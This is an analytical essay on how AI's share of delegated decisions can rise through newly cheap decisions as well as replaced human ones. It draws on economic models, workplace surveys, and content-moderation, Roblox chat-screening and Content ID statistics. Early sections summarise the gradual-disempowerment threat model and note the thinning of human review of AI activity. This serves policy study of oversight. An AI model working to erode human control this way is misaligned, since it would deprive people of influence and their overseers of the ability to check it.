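# The growing denominator problem: caps on AI's share of decisions when AI makes new decisions cheap

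## What a share of delegated decisions measures and why its total can grow

The share of delegated decisions is a proposed measure of how much control people have handed to artificial intelligence (AI). It is the number of decisions AI systems make in a stated domain and period, divided by the total number that people and AI systems make there in that period. If an AI system decides 300 of the 1,000 loan applications a bank receives in a month, and staff decide the rest, the share is 30%. A regulator could track the share from year to year and could also cap it.

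The growing denominator problem is a weakness of this measure. AI's share of decisions can rise even when people make as many decisions as before. AI takes over some decisions from people, but it also makes decisions that nobody made before, because it makes prediction easy enough for them to be worthwhile. For example, a shop that used to charge everyone the same price might use AI to set a separate price for each customer. Each of these new decisions adds to the total from which AI's share is calculated.

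### The argument for counting

The main reason to count decisions is concern about slow change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or a sudden jump in what AI can do. In their account, all three serve human wants fairly well because people steer them on purpose, through votes, purchases, strikes and boycotts, and because they depend on human labour and thought. That dependence gives people influence even when nobody is trying to steer. For instance, a government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs those citizens to be productive and cooperative.

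The erosion would be gradual. A firm finds that AI chooses suppliers or allocates money faster and better than its managers do, so it lets the AI decide. Rivals that insist on close human oversight fall behind, so they do the same. As firms and governments come to need people less, people lose leverage, and their deliberate efforts to steer these institutions become less effective. A strike, for example, achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work. Losses in one system then spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for more of it, and a state that supports its citizens out of AI profits gains power over them. The economy might look healthy throughout, because output could grow quickly while people's part in economic decisions shrank.

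If ordinary growth figures can mask the change, other measurements are needed to detect it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several, including AI's share of national income, the amount of unsupervised AI spending, and "the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems". They list this last measure without defining "major" or "primarily", and they suggest tracking it but do not propose a cap. Their possible limits on AI include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI's autonomy in particular domains. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value firms lose to a limit, the harder they will try to get around it. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence, and a plain share of decisions does not separate the two.

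Others have used similar fractions for different purposes. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats a rising share of machine-originated decisions as one sign that an organisation has made AI easy to deploy without strengthening the boundaries around it. For software operations, it suggests measuring the fraction of actions, such as deployments and repairs, that AI tools initiate, and the rate at which people override them. By contrast, *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring businesses, gives higher marks for a larger automated share. A firm gets the lowest mark on its scale if people make all recurring decisions, and the highest if automation handles more than 55% of them and people review only the exceptions.

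A serious objection to treating any such figure as a measure of lost control is that people have always delegated decisions to employees, agents and machines while keeping the power to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the existential danger is permanently losing the means to revise objectives, rules and authority, rather than delegation itself. By that standard, a company whose AI makes 90% of its decisions, under a board that can switch it off tomorrow, is safer than one whose AI makes 10% and cannot be removed. The share is at best an early and indirect sign of lost control, though it has some value as a warning if Kulveit and colleagues are right that dependence on AI makes delegation harder to reverse.

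### The terms

Here, a decision is a choice of action that depends on information about the case. A rule is the same action in every case, such as charging all customers one price. The share of delegated decisions is the number of AI decisions divided by a denominator that counts all decisions, human and AI.

A share-based cap limits AI to a stated percentage of the decisions counted, while an absolute cap limits it to a stated number, whatever the total. The difference matters when totals are large, because a small share can still be a great many cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with an AI assistant and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. They point out that even rates this low mean a meaningful number of cases, given how much people use these assistants.

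An AI decision is a replacement if a person would otherwise have made it, and an addition if nobody would have. The displacement rate, ρ, is the fraction of AI decisions that are replacements.

Even the numerator is less simple than it looks, because AI often proposes and a person chooses. *Atria Dawn*, a 2026 report that covers decisions in AI-assisted projects, shows how much depends on the convention. For choices of method or parameters, *Atria Dawn* (2026) found that AI proposed and a person selected in 55.4% of cases, while AI made the final choice in only 9.2%. Crediting each decision to whoever makes the final choice gives the lower figure. That convention flatters the humans if they approve proposals without reading them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define delegation by what the person does: someone delegates when they adopt an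 AI recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison of alternatives or little thought. They conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to tell how widespread this is. A tally of final choices would miss it altogether. (What to count as one decision raises disputes of its own.)

### An office that makes 100 decisions a day

Suppose people in an office make 100 decisions a day on whether to refund a customer. If the manager gives 50 of those decisions to an AI system, AI's share is 50%.

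Suppose instead that the staff keep making all 100 decisions. The office also receives 100 small claims a day, which it has always paid without looking at them. The manager now has the AI system examine each small claim and decide whether to pay. The system makes 100 new decisions, the total rises to 200, and AI's share is again 50%.

| | Human decisions | AI decisions | Total | AI's share | Displacement rate ρ |
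|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% | – |
| AI takes over 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| AI adds 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 0 |

A share-based cap treats the two arrangements alike. A 50% cap permits both and a 40% cap forbids both, although the staff lose half their decisions in one and none in the other. An absolute cap distinguishes between them, but it may permit the wrong one. A limit of 60 AI decisions a day would let the manager take 50 decisions away from the staff but would stop the system from examining the small claims.

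Reporting the number of AI decisions alongside the share helps. *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* (2025), a blog post on tracking the adoption of AI products, borrows the idea from online shopping: if people buy online more often but the online share of their purchases stays flat, the internet has increased shopping overall and not merely replaced trips to the shops. Similarly, if AI makes 50% of an office's decisions, people make 50 when AI makes 50, and 100 when AI makes 100. The share can also rise when AI adds decisions. In the office, it goes from zero to 50% even if every AI decision is an addition, so a rising share doesn't prove that AI is replacing human decisions.

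We also can't tell from the counts alone whether AI decisions replace human ones, because that depends on what would have happened without the AI. Suppose refund requests double from 100 to 200 a day, and the office buys an AI system instead of hiring more people to handle them. People still make 100 decisions and AI makes 100, as in the last line of the table, but here all the AI decisions replace ones that the new hires would have made. The office's records don't show this because they don't include people it never hired.

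Additions can also reduce human influence. When the office paid every small claim without looking, it was following a rule that a person had chosen. Once the AI system judges those claims one by one, the staff still make all their old decisions, but the person who set the rule has less say over what happens to those customers. A displacement rate of zero therefore shows that AI has taken no individual decision from a person, but people may still control less of the outcome than before.

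### Signs of replacement and addition at work

Surveys suggest that AI is both replacing existing work and adding new work, although they ask about tasks, not decisions. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey that the research organisation ran with the polling firm Ipsos. Among employed Americans who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, 27% said it had replaced some of their existing tasks and 21% said they had started new tasks because of it. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey that looked specifically for replacement. In it, 20% of employed adults said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

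These figures count workers, so they give no displacement rate. Two other sources come closer to one. Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. *Atria Dawn* reports that participants judged 151 of 455 completed tasks (33.2%) infeasible without AI. If these self-reports are roughly right, additions were a substantial minority of AI-assisted work in both groups. But *Atria Dawn* also reports that people chose the goals for 144 of those 151 tasks, so AI can make a task possible without choosing its goal. The argument that additions can be the majority depends on systems that run at much higher volume than a person with an assistant.

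AI companies are beginning to show how a high volume of AI work affects AI's share of the total. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. They judge that decision-making is still the part of this work that people have handed over least. In OpenAI's research organisation, they cite 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour, which puts AI's share of workdays at about 85%. The AI effort comes on top of the researchers' own, and much of it may be work for which the company would never have hired people, so the 85% share does not mean that researchers have stopped doing 85% of what they used to do.

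The same report gives an example of a human share that is tiny because the total is vast. Anthropic's staff read about 50 records of AI activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand records, so the total must be between 50 and 100 million, and the human share is 0.0001% or less. If AI activity doubled and staff still read 50 records, their share would halve. Pistillo and colleagues treat this as bad for oversight, and it is, but it is not evidence that people have stopped doing reviews they used to do.

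### A published index

At least one project has tried to measure delegation across society with a single number. thinkwright's *AI Delegation Curve* presents a score from 0 to 100 as the percentage of consequential decisions that AI makes. It is modeled on the Keeling Curve, the long-running record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The index covers nine domains: content moderation, algorithmic trading, code generation, customer support, credit decisions, medical diagnostics, legal AI, hiring and education. The project updates the score regularly so readers can follow the shape of the curve.

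The index in thinkwright's *delegation curve* is a weighted average of scores, not a percentage of decisions, although the project's repository describes it as tracking what percentage of consequential decisions are delegated to AI. For each domain, the project collects three or four indicators from sources such as transparency reports, regulatory filings and surveys. It scores each indicator by its position between a historical baseline and a theoretical ceiling, takes a weighted average of those scores for each domain, and then averages the domains in the same way. An indicator with a baseline of 20% and a ceiling of 100% would score 50 when it stood at 60%, halfway between the two. The project publishes its values, formulas and weights in the repository, where anyone can check them.

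That description is too strong, because the index does not count all decisions. Retail pricing is not among the nine domains, so a retailer that began setting a million individual prices a day would not change the score unless one of the indicators happened to register it. In a plain count, content moderation decisions would far outnumber hiring decisions, but averaging keeps the busiest domain from dominating the score. The drawback is that readers cannot tell from the score whether AI has replaced human decisions or added to them. A regulator also could not use the score to tell a company how many decisions it may delegate.

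### The absence of a cap in law

No jurisdiction is known to cap the share of decisions that an organisation may delegate to AI. The closest rule is Article 13 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), which restricts AI in the intellectual professions, such as law, to instrumental and supporting activities and requires that human intellectual work prevail. *Trust at the core*, a commentary by lawyers in MediaLaws, explains that "prevail" is a qualitative term that refers to human critical judgment and the power to make the final decision, rather than to more than half of the work. On that reading, a lawyer could comply while letting AI produce most of the pages in a file, but not while letting it settle the one question that mattered. The commentary found no equivalent requirement in Spain, France, Germany, Finland or Ireland.

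Elsewhere, lawmakers have restricted delegation by type of decision. Article 15 of the Italian law reserves to judges every decision on the interpretation of the law, the facts and the evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the European Union's data protection law gives people a qualified right against decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way.

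None of these provisions depends on the total number of decisions. A judge's duty to decide a case personally stays the same whether the court's software makes ten other decisions that day or ten million. A cap on AI's share of decisions would depend on the total, which AI can easily enlarge. It is unclear whether such a cap still means anything when most AI decisions are new ones rather than ones people used to make.

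## How cheap prediction turns fixed rules into decisions

### Why people avoid deciding

Judging a case on its merits takes time and attention, so people and institutions look for ways to avoid it. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) use the term "second-order decision" for choosing in advance a strategy that removes later decisions or makes them easier. For example, a parent who always buckles the children into the back seat doesn't have to weigh the risks of each trip.

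Strategies for making decisions include rules, presumptions and delegation. A rule settles nearly every case in advance, so it takes thought to write but little to apply. A presumption works like a rule until someone shows that the circumstances are unusual. Delegation takes little effort from the person who delegates, but someone else has to do the work.

These strategies also produce mistakes. An airline that bars all pilots over 70 loses some who fly well, but it avoids judging each older pilot's competence. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit argue that sensible people try to minimise the combined burden of making decisions and getting them wrong. If making good decisions were no burden, it would be best to judge every case individually, except when people want to avoid responsibility for a choice or need to know in advance what others will do.

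AI weakens the argument for fixed rules because it makes individual cases less expensive to judge. It also makes delegation more attractive, since software can do the delegated work far more cheaply than a colleague. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) treats acting on an AI recommendation as delegation in Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's sense. An AI decision adds to the total number of decisions when a rule would otherwise have settled the case, but it replaces an existing decision when a colleague would otherwise have made the judgment.

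### A model of when to decide

In the theoretical paper *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (2022), the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb work out when it is better to switch from following a fixed rule to making a decision. In their model, someone chooses between two actions without knowing which of two states the world is in. Each action is right in one state and wrong in the other.

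The office that pays every small claim without looking fits this model. It can pay a claim or refuse it, and the claim is either valid or invalid. The model has five quantities:

- **R** is the payoff when the action suits the state, such as paying a valid claim.
- **r** is the lower payoff when it doesn't. The difference, R − r, is the stakes.
- **p** is the probability of the more common state, here the fraction of claims that are valid. It is above one half.
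- **e** is the accuracy of the prediction, the probability that it identifies the state correctly.
- **λ** is the cost of processing the information about one case and acting on it.

Without a prediction, the best the office can do is to follow the rule that suits the more common state and pay every claim. The rule is right with probability p, so its average payoff is pR + (1 − p)r. If the office follows the prediction instead, it is right with probability e but pays λ each time, so its average payoff is eR + (1 − e)r − λ. Subtracting one from the other shows that deciding is at least as good as the rule when

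(e − p)(R − r) ≥ λ.

The left side is the benefit of deciding, which is how much more often the prediction is right than the rule, multiplied by the value of being right. The right side is the cost. A prediction can be fairly accurate and still have no value. If 90% of claims are valid, a system that judges claims correctly 85% of the time is worse than paying every claim, even if the system is free.

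Suppose instead that 85% of claims are valid and the system is right 95% of the time, so that e − p = 0.1. If judging a claim costs $2, the office should judge only claims with stakes of at least $20, because a tenth of $20 is $2. If it costs one cent, the threshold falls to 10 cents. The table shows the lowest stakes that make a decision worthwhile at several costs and accuracies.

| Cost per case (λ) | e − p = 0.05 | e − p = 0.1 | e − p = 0.2 |
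|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $40.00 | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| $0.20 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| $0.01 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.05 |

### Why the added decisions have lower and lower stakes

When the cost falls from $2 to one cent, cases with stakes between 10 cents and $20 move from the rule to individual judgment. The office was already judging cases with higher stakes. As long as accuracy stays the same, each further fall in cost adds cases with lower stakes than any the office judged before.

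Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a month, of which 100 have stakes of $200, 900 have stakes of $30 and 9,000 have stakes of $1. When judging a case costs $2, staff judge the 1,000 claims with the highest stakes and a rule settles the rest. When it costs one cent, the other 9,000 become worth judging too. If the office gives those to an AI system and staff keep their 1,000, AI makes 90% of the decisions, all of them new decisions on claims the rule used to settle. Those claims carry 16% of the money at stake.

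AI has to make the 9,000 new decisions because people are too expensive. Four minutes of work by a clerk who earns $30 an hour costs $2, and one cent pays for 1.2 seconds, which is too short for anyone to exercise much judgment. Agrawal and colleagues expect the shift from rules to decisions to increase the use of human judgment, which is plausible for the larger cases.

An earlier model by the same economists covers the case where people nominally remain in charge. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), a person can oversee many kinds of decision but gets worse at judging each kind as the number of kinds grows. The person does best to concentrate on the decisions where judgment is worth most and leave the rest to the machine, including some that a person would have made better. A busy supervisor would therefore leave the added low-stakes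 decisions to the machine.

The same fall in cost gives the office a reason to replace its staff's decisions. If the AI system is as accurate as the clerks, handing over the first 1,000 claims saves $1.99 each, or $1,990 a month. Judging the other 9,000 individually gains the office only nine cents each, or $810. If the office did both, its displacement rate would be 0.1, because 1,000 of the AI's 10,000 decisions would be replacements, but its staff would have lost every decision they used to make. The displacement rate can therefore be low either because AI has replaced few human decisions or because it has replaced all of them and added many more.

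Greater accuracy can justify keeping clerks on larger claims. On a $200 claim, being right one percentage point more often is worth $2, which just covers the extra cost of using a clerk. On a $30 claim, the clerk would have to be right almost seven points more often to cover that cost. An office trying to limit costs would therefore tend to keep people on the highest-stakes claims, as long as they still judge those claims better.

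The result about falling stakes concerns lower costs, but better accuracy can add decisions at any level of stakes. If a rule is right 95% of the time and so is the best available prediction, nobody has a reason to judge even a $1,000 case individually. If the prediction's accuracy rises to 97%, judging that case becomes worth $20. AI has become both cheaper and more accurate, so some of the decisions it adds could have high stakes.

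The amount of computation needed also differs from case to case. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computation as those matched to the worst-paid third, partly because work in well-paid occupations involves more elaborate products. If important decisions also take more computation, the threshold will be higher for them and lower for trivial ones, so an even larger share of the added decisions would be low-stakes.

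A more serious limitation is that R and r are payoffs to whoever chooses the method, so a decision that counts as low-stakes in the model can matter a great deal to the person it concerns. For example, wrongly refusing a small claim might cost the office a few cents in goodwill but leave the customer unable to pay a bill.

### When the rule survives

Organisations adapt to their rules, which makes the rules harder to beat. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish protection, which makes the bad state less likely, from insurance, which makes it less costly. Building in brick is protection against fire, and a fire brigade on call is insurance. If protection has raised the rule's success rate by x and insurance has raised the payoff from a mistake by Δ, a decision is worthwhile only when

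(e − p − x)(R − r − Δ) ≥ λ.

Suppose a mistake costs $30, a prediction is right 10 percentage points more often than the rule, and each prediction costs $2. Deciding each case is then worth $3, more than the prediction costs, so the organisation does better to drop the rule. But if it has already spent money to make the rule right three points more often and to cut the cost of a mistake by $5, the benefit of deciding falls to 7% of $25, or $1.75, and it does better to keep the rule. If a prediction cost one cent, dropping the rule would again be better.

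Such precautions can also hide the need for a prediction. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of airport terminals, which have filled with shops and restaurants because travellers arrive early in case of delays. When waiting is comfortable, fewer people notice that a good prediction of the time needed to reach the gate would be useful. The decisions that prediction could add are therefore hard to count in advance, since an organisation may not think of its own habits as rules.

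A rule can also be worth keeping when the mistake it avoids costs much more than the one it makes. The basic model, in which higher stakes favour deciding, assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the rule always takes the same action. It is wrong half the time, so if each of its mistakes costs $10, it loses $5 a case on average. A system that is right 90% of the time makes the rule's kind of mistake in 5% of cases and the opposite mistake, which the rule never makes, in another 5%. If the opposite mistake also costs $10, the system loses $1 a case. If it costs $100, the system loses $5.50, and the rule is better even when predictions are free.

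This helps explain why a shop might let AI recommend products freely but an airline wouldn't let it decide which flights need life vests. Organisations still use AI for some choices where one kind of error is much worse than the other. Agrawal and colleagues note that Facebook uses AI to identify unsafe posts, where errors can be serious, and employs thousands of people alongside it.

A rule can also be valuable because other people rely on it. Agrawal and colleagues add a second person, who benefits from coordinating with the first. If one department always charges the same price, another can plan production around it. Once the first department follows predictions, its prices vary and the second has to guess, a problem they call the AI bullwhip effect.

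The cost can be large compared with the benefit of deciding. If the rule is right 85% of the time and the prediction 95%, the first department departs from its usual action in 18.5% of cases. At $10 per mismatch, that averages $1.85 a case. Even if processing costs only one cent, the stakes must reach $18.60 before a decision is worthwhile, compared with 10 cents when nobody else depends on the choice.

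The departments can avoid mismatches by communicating. If it costs five cents to pass on each choice, the threshold falls to 60 cents. But the second department then also varies its action from case to case, so its fixed rule becomes a decision too. Cheap communication can therefore spread new decisions from one part of an organisation to another.

Agrawal and colleagues expect firms to reorganise so that their decisions can vary together. They disagree with the economist Timothy Bresnahan, who argues that firms will adopt AI only for tasks that stand apart from the rest of their work. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's point about planning suggests a firmer limit on replacing rules with decisions, because people outside the organisation also need predictability. In a 2023 restatement, also called *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein writes that the need for planning can favour rules even over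 decisions that are correct and costless. A tax authority could perhaps calculate a fairer rate for each household every week, but households would then struggle to plan their budgets.

The model predicts the direction of change, "more decisions and fewer rules", but not how many rules will become decisions. It was published in June 2022, before ChatGPT, with statistical prediction systems in mind. AI agents that also carry out the chosen action should lower λ further, since no person has to read the prediction. It is an empirical question whether the additions have outnumbered the replacements.

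### Evidence from the workplace

There is little direct evidence on additions, and most of it comes from asking people what they would have done without AI. In one of the most specific estimates, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* defines such work as work that "no one would have done" without Claude, which excludes tasks that a colleague would have picked up.

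Much of the extra work fits the prediction that it would be low-stakes. Anthropic lists interactive dashboards, documentation, additional testing and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. In its analysis of how staff used Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic classed 8.6% of tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that people usually leave alone. Staff also mentioned scaling up projects, so not all the extra work was minor.

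The figure is approximate because respondents chose from five bands. The lowest was 0–20%, so someone for whom Claude had added nothing gave the same answer as someone for whom it had added 19%. The respondents did not answer anonymously, and about half had volunteered after seeing a post on an internal channel, so people who liked Claude may have been more likely to reply.

Subtracting 27% from 100% also doesn't give a displacement rate of 0.73 for AI decisions, because the staff were estimating amounts of work, and one piece of work can involve many decisions or none worth counting. More than half of them said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so people were still making many of the decisions in the work that Claude helped with. The survey also didn't measure how much work had moved from colleagues to Claude. In an interview, one employee said they now asked more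 questions overall but took 80–90% of them to Claude, which suggests that some of the questions Claude answered were new and others would once have gone to colleagues.

In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, 20% of workers said AI had taken over tasks once handed to other people. The survey covered 1,106 employed US adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses, so it represents American workers far better than a survey of one AI company could. Epoch AI asked about ten common tasks and counted only those that AI now did entirely or almost entirely. Respondents most often reported this for analysing data (7.1% of respondents), reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%).

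The survey counted workers, so someone who hands AI one report a year counts the same as someone who hands it a hundred a week. The 20% also leaves out tasks that respondents used to do themselves, which are replacements too. Because it is a share of workers, it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 27%, which is a share of work.

In Epoch AI's March 2026 survey, 27% of people who use AI for work reported replaced tasks and 21% reported new ones. Nearly half of those with new tasks had lost none of their old ones, so about 10% had only new tasks, 11% had both, and 16% had only replaced tasks. Wilkins, who covered the same poll for Futurism, gives lower figures for all full-time workers, with 20% reporting replaced tasks and 15% reporting new ones. Replacement is somewhat more common than addition in both groups.

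*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a much larger Danish survey, from late 2024, of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where AI chatbots are especially useful. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the chatbots, rising to 17% where employers promoted AI. Some of these tasks were checking AI output or writing policies for its use. AI can therefore add human decisions to the denominator as well as its own, and the added human decisions would lower AI's share.

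Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the answers to official employment records and found no effect on hours or earnings, ruling out average changes of more than 2%. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. The chatbots evidently changed what people did more than how much they worked, though they were far less capable than the AI agents of 2026. More recently, in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the users who reported the largest gains were in the best- and worst-paid occupations, and they most often attributed those gains to doing new tasks.

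Other surveys bear on whether the added work is worth less. In early 2026, METR (2026), an AI research nonprofit, asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. The median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on how METR asked. METR had expected such a gap, on the theory that people use AI for less valuable tasks that it has made quicker to do. METR also examined one respondent who reported at least a tenfold gain in value. It judged that AI agents really were doing an impressive quantity of work for that person, but that the gain was probably in speed or quantity rather than value.

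We would expect this gap if added decisions have falling stakes, but it doesn't prove that they do. METR did not ask about individual decisions, and the value of additional work can also fall because people need only so much of the same thing. The respondents were not a representative sample, and only about 2% of those METR emailed took part. People are also poor judges of what AI does for them. In a METR study from early 2025, participants overestimated its effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

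The tasks people refuse to do without AI may be more informative than their estimates. In a separate METR study, software developers proposed their own tasks, knowing they might have to do them without AI. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers held some tasks back because they did not want to do them unaided, even at $50 an hour. Some of these may be tasks that nobody would do without AI, while others may be ordinary work that developers no longer want to do by hand. Distinguishing the two would require tracking whether anyone did the tasks once AI was unavailable.

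## Moderation, copyright claims and benefit checks on cases that once went unexamined

Surveys can only record what people say they would have done without AI. Online platforms publish something closer to a count of decisions, because laws and lawsuits have pushed them to report how many posts, messages and videos they check or restrict. Similar figures exist for an Australian benefits scheme. Much of this software is older than today's AI, and some of it applied fixed formulas, but all of it examined cases that people had no time to examine.

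### Restrictions on online content

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts content a user has posted must tell the user why. This explanation, called a statement of reasons, also goes into a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. One entry, the Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), concerns a developer tool uploaded to the gaming platform Roblox on 9 July 2026. It cites a ban on terrorist and violent extremist content as the ground for the restriction, and records that software both found the tool and made the decision the same day.

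In September 2026 the database showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The platforms had marked 43% of them as fully automated. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a compilation of the same data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, so much of the volume has little to do with what people say online.

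Social platforms account for far less, and their daily volume has barely changed. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) counted 353 million statements from the eight largest social platforms in the database's first 100 days, about 3.5 million a day. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million for the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. There is no sign in these figures that better AI has led social platforms to restrict more posts in total, but the comparison is rough because platforms label similar actions so differently.

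TikTok is the most automated of the eight by its own labels, having marked 91% of its 169 million statements as fully automated. Its worldwide reports go back further than the database and count the videos that software removed separately. Tubefilter's *TikTok Removed 82 Million Videos, 9.6 Billion Fake Likes* (2021) gives the figures for spring 2021. IT-Online gives them for the end of 2025 and, in a later article, for early 2026.

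| Quarter | Videos removed | By automation | Otherwise | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2021 | 81.5 million | 17.0 million | 64.6 million | 21% |
| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 22.7 million | 87% |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 6.0 million | 97% |

On TikTok, the number of removals by people fell along with their share. Between 2021 and early 2026, quarterly automated removals rose by 161 million and other removals fell by 59 million. If moderators would otherwise have kept up their 2021 pace, a little over a third of the extra automated removals replaced their work and the rest were additions. The sudden drop in other removals from 22.7 million to 6.0 million suggests that TikTok may have changed its definitions, but ending the comparison at the 2025 quarter gives a similar share of replacements, a little under a third.

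The true displacement rate could be higher, because TikTok has also grown. Keenan (2021) reported in *TikTok's Q2 2021 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* that removals were less than 1% of uploads, so users uploaded at least 8 billion videos that quarter. TikTok gave a removal rate of 0.5% for early 2026, which implies about 37 billion uploads. Without automation, TikTok might have hired many more moderators to keep up.

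TikTok has cut its moderation staff in Europe. It reported 6,287 moderators for the EU in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* gives 5,807 for December 2024. By the first half of 2026 the number was 3,738, according to Social Media Today. That was 64 more than six months earlier but 41% fewer than in the first half of 2024, and TikTok had gained tens of millions of EU users in the meantime.

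Removals are also only part of a moderator's work. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. That leaves about 6 million for the 3,738 moderators, or roughly 13 each per working day. They presumably spend most of their time on decisions these totals don't count, such as reviewing a post and leaving it up.

The totals can jump for reasons unrelated to whether a person or an AI decides. TikTok removed 27.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), and 112 million in the second half. The second figure includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

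### Screening every message

A platform files a statement of reasons in the EU database only when it restricts something. If its software scans a message and lets it through, the database has no record of the decision. On a chat service, nearly all decisions go unrecorded this way.

Roblox, whose users include many children, screens every message before other users see it. Roblox (2025) reports that its text filters handle an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. Each message passes through several models trained to detect different violations. One detects only personal information, such as details that would let a stranger contact a child outside the platform. If a model detects a violation, the system blocks the text within milliseconds.

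People could not do this at any plausible cost. Roblox handles about 70,000 messages a second on an average day, so if a moderator needed four seconds to read each one, it would need about 280,000 moderators working at all times. At $30 an hour, they would cost about $200 million a day. Roblox itself estimates that it would need hundreds of thousands of moderators for chat alone. Almost all of its screening decisions are therefore additions to the total number of decisions.

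Some of the growth in the denominator came before AI, however. Roblox built a text filter with fixed rules more than a decade ago and switched to machine learning in about 2020. The newer models took over a task that cruder software was already doing.

Roblox's human reviewers have fared differently from TikTok's. When the company was small, the founder and others reviewed content by hand. Roblox now employs thousands of people to handle unusual cases, complex investigations and appeals, and to check and train its models. They almost certainly make more decisions than the original reviewers did, but the share of decisions made by people has fallen from nearly all to almost none.

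The number of messages keeps growing even when Roblox gives AI no new tasks. Users produced 282 billion pieces of content of all kinds in the third quarter of 2023, about 3.1 billion a day, and software screened all of it, according to Roblox's *California AB 587 Transparency Report*. By early 2025, chat alone had reached twice that rate. Daily users had increased by only 40%, from 70 million to 98 million, so most of the increase came from each user sending more.

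Very few of these decisions lead to any action. In the 2023 quarter, Roblox flagged 15.2 million items for harassment, hate speech or extremism, about one in every 18,500 it screened. Humans therefore appear to play a much larger role when only restrictions are counted than when all screening is counted. In 2025, Roblox took 2.56 million measures in the EU on its own initiative, 71% of them by solely automated means, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). If every screened message counted as a decision, the automated share would be above 99.9%, even with a generous allowance for cases that moderators reviewed without acting.

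Some services scan for a single, very serious violation. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 for images and videos of child sexual abuse and identified about 26,000, or about one in 370,000, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Providers mostly compare a digital fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of known abuse images, which doesn't require AI. A mistake in a case of suspected abuse could leave a child in danger or lead to a false accusation, so scanning at high volume can add some decisions with very high stakes to billions that hardly matter.

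### Copyright claims

Copyright holders once had to find copies of their work on YouTube and ask for their removal one by one. In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion, and YouTube launched Content ID, a system that looks for copies automatically. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), describes how it works. A rights holder supplies a reference recording and chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, track their audience or collect their advertising revenue. The software then compares every upload with the reference files and applies that choice to any match.

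YouTube's Content ID made 2.2 billion automated copyright claims in 2024, up from nearly 2 billion in 2023, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Arnórsson and colleagues, citing YouTube's latest figures, put the 2025 total at about 2.5 billion. In 2024, people filed just over 3 million claims through YouTube's public form, and rights holders with access to Content ID made about 6.9 million more by hand. Together these come to less than half of 1% of the automated claims that year.

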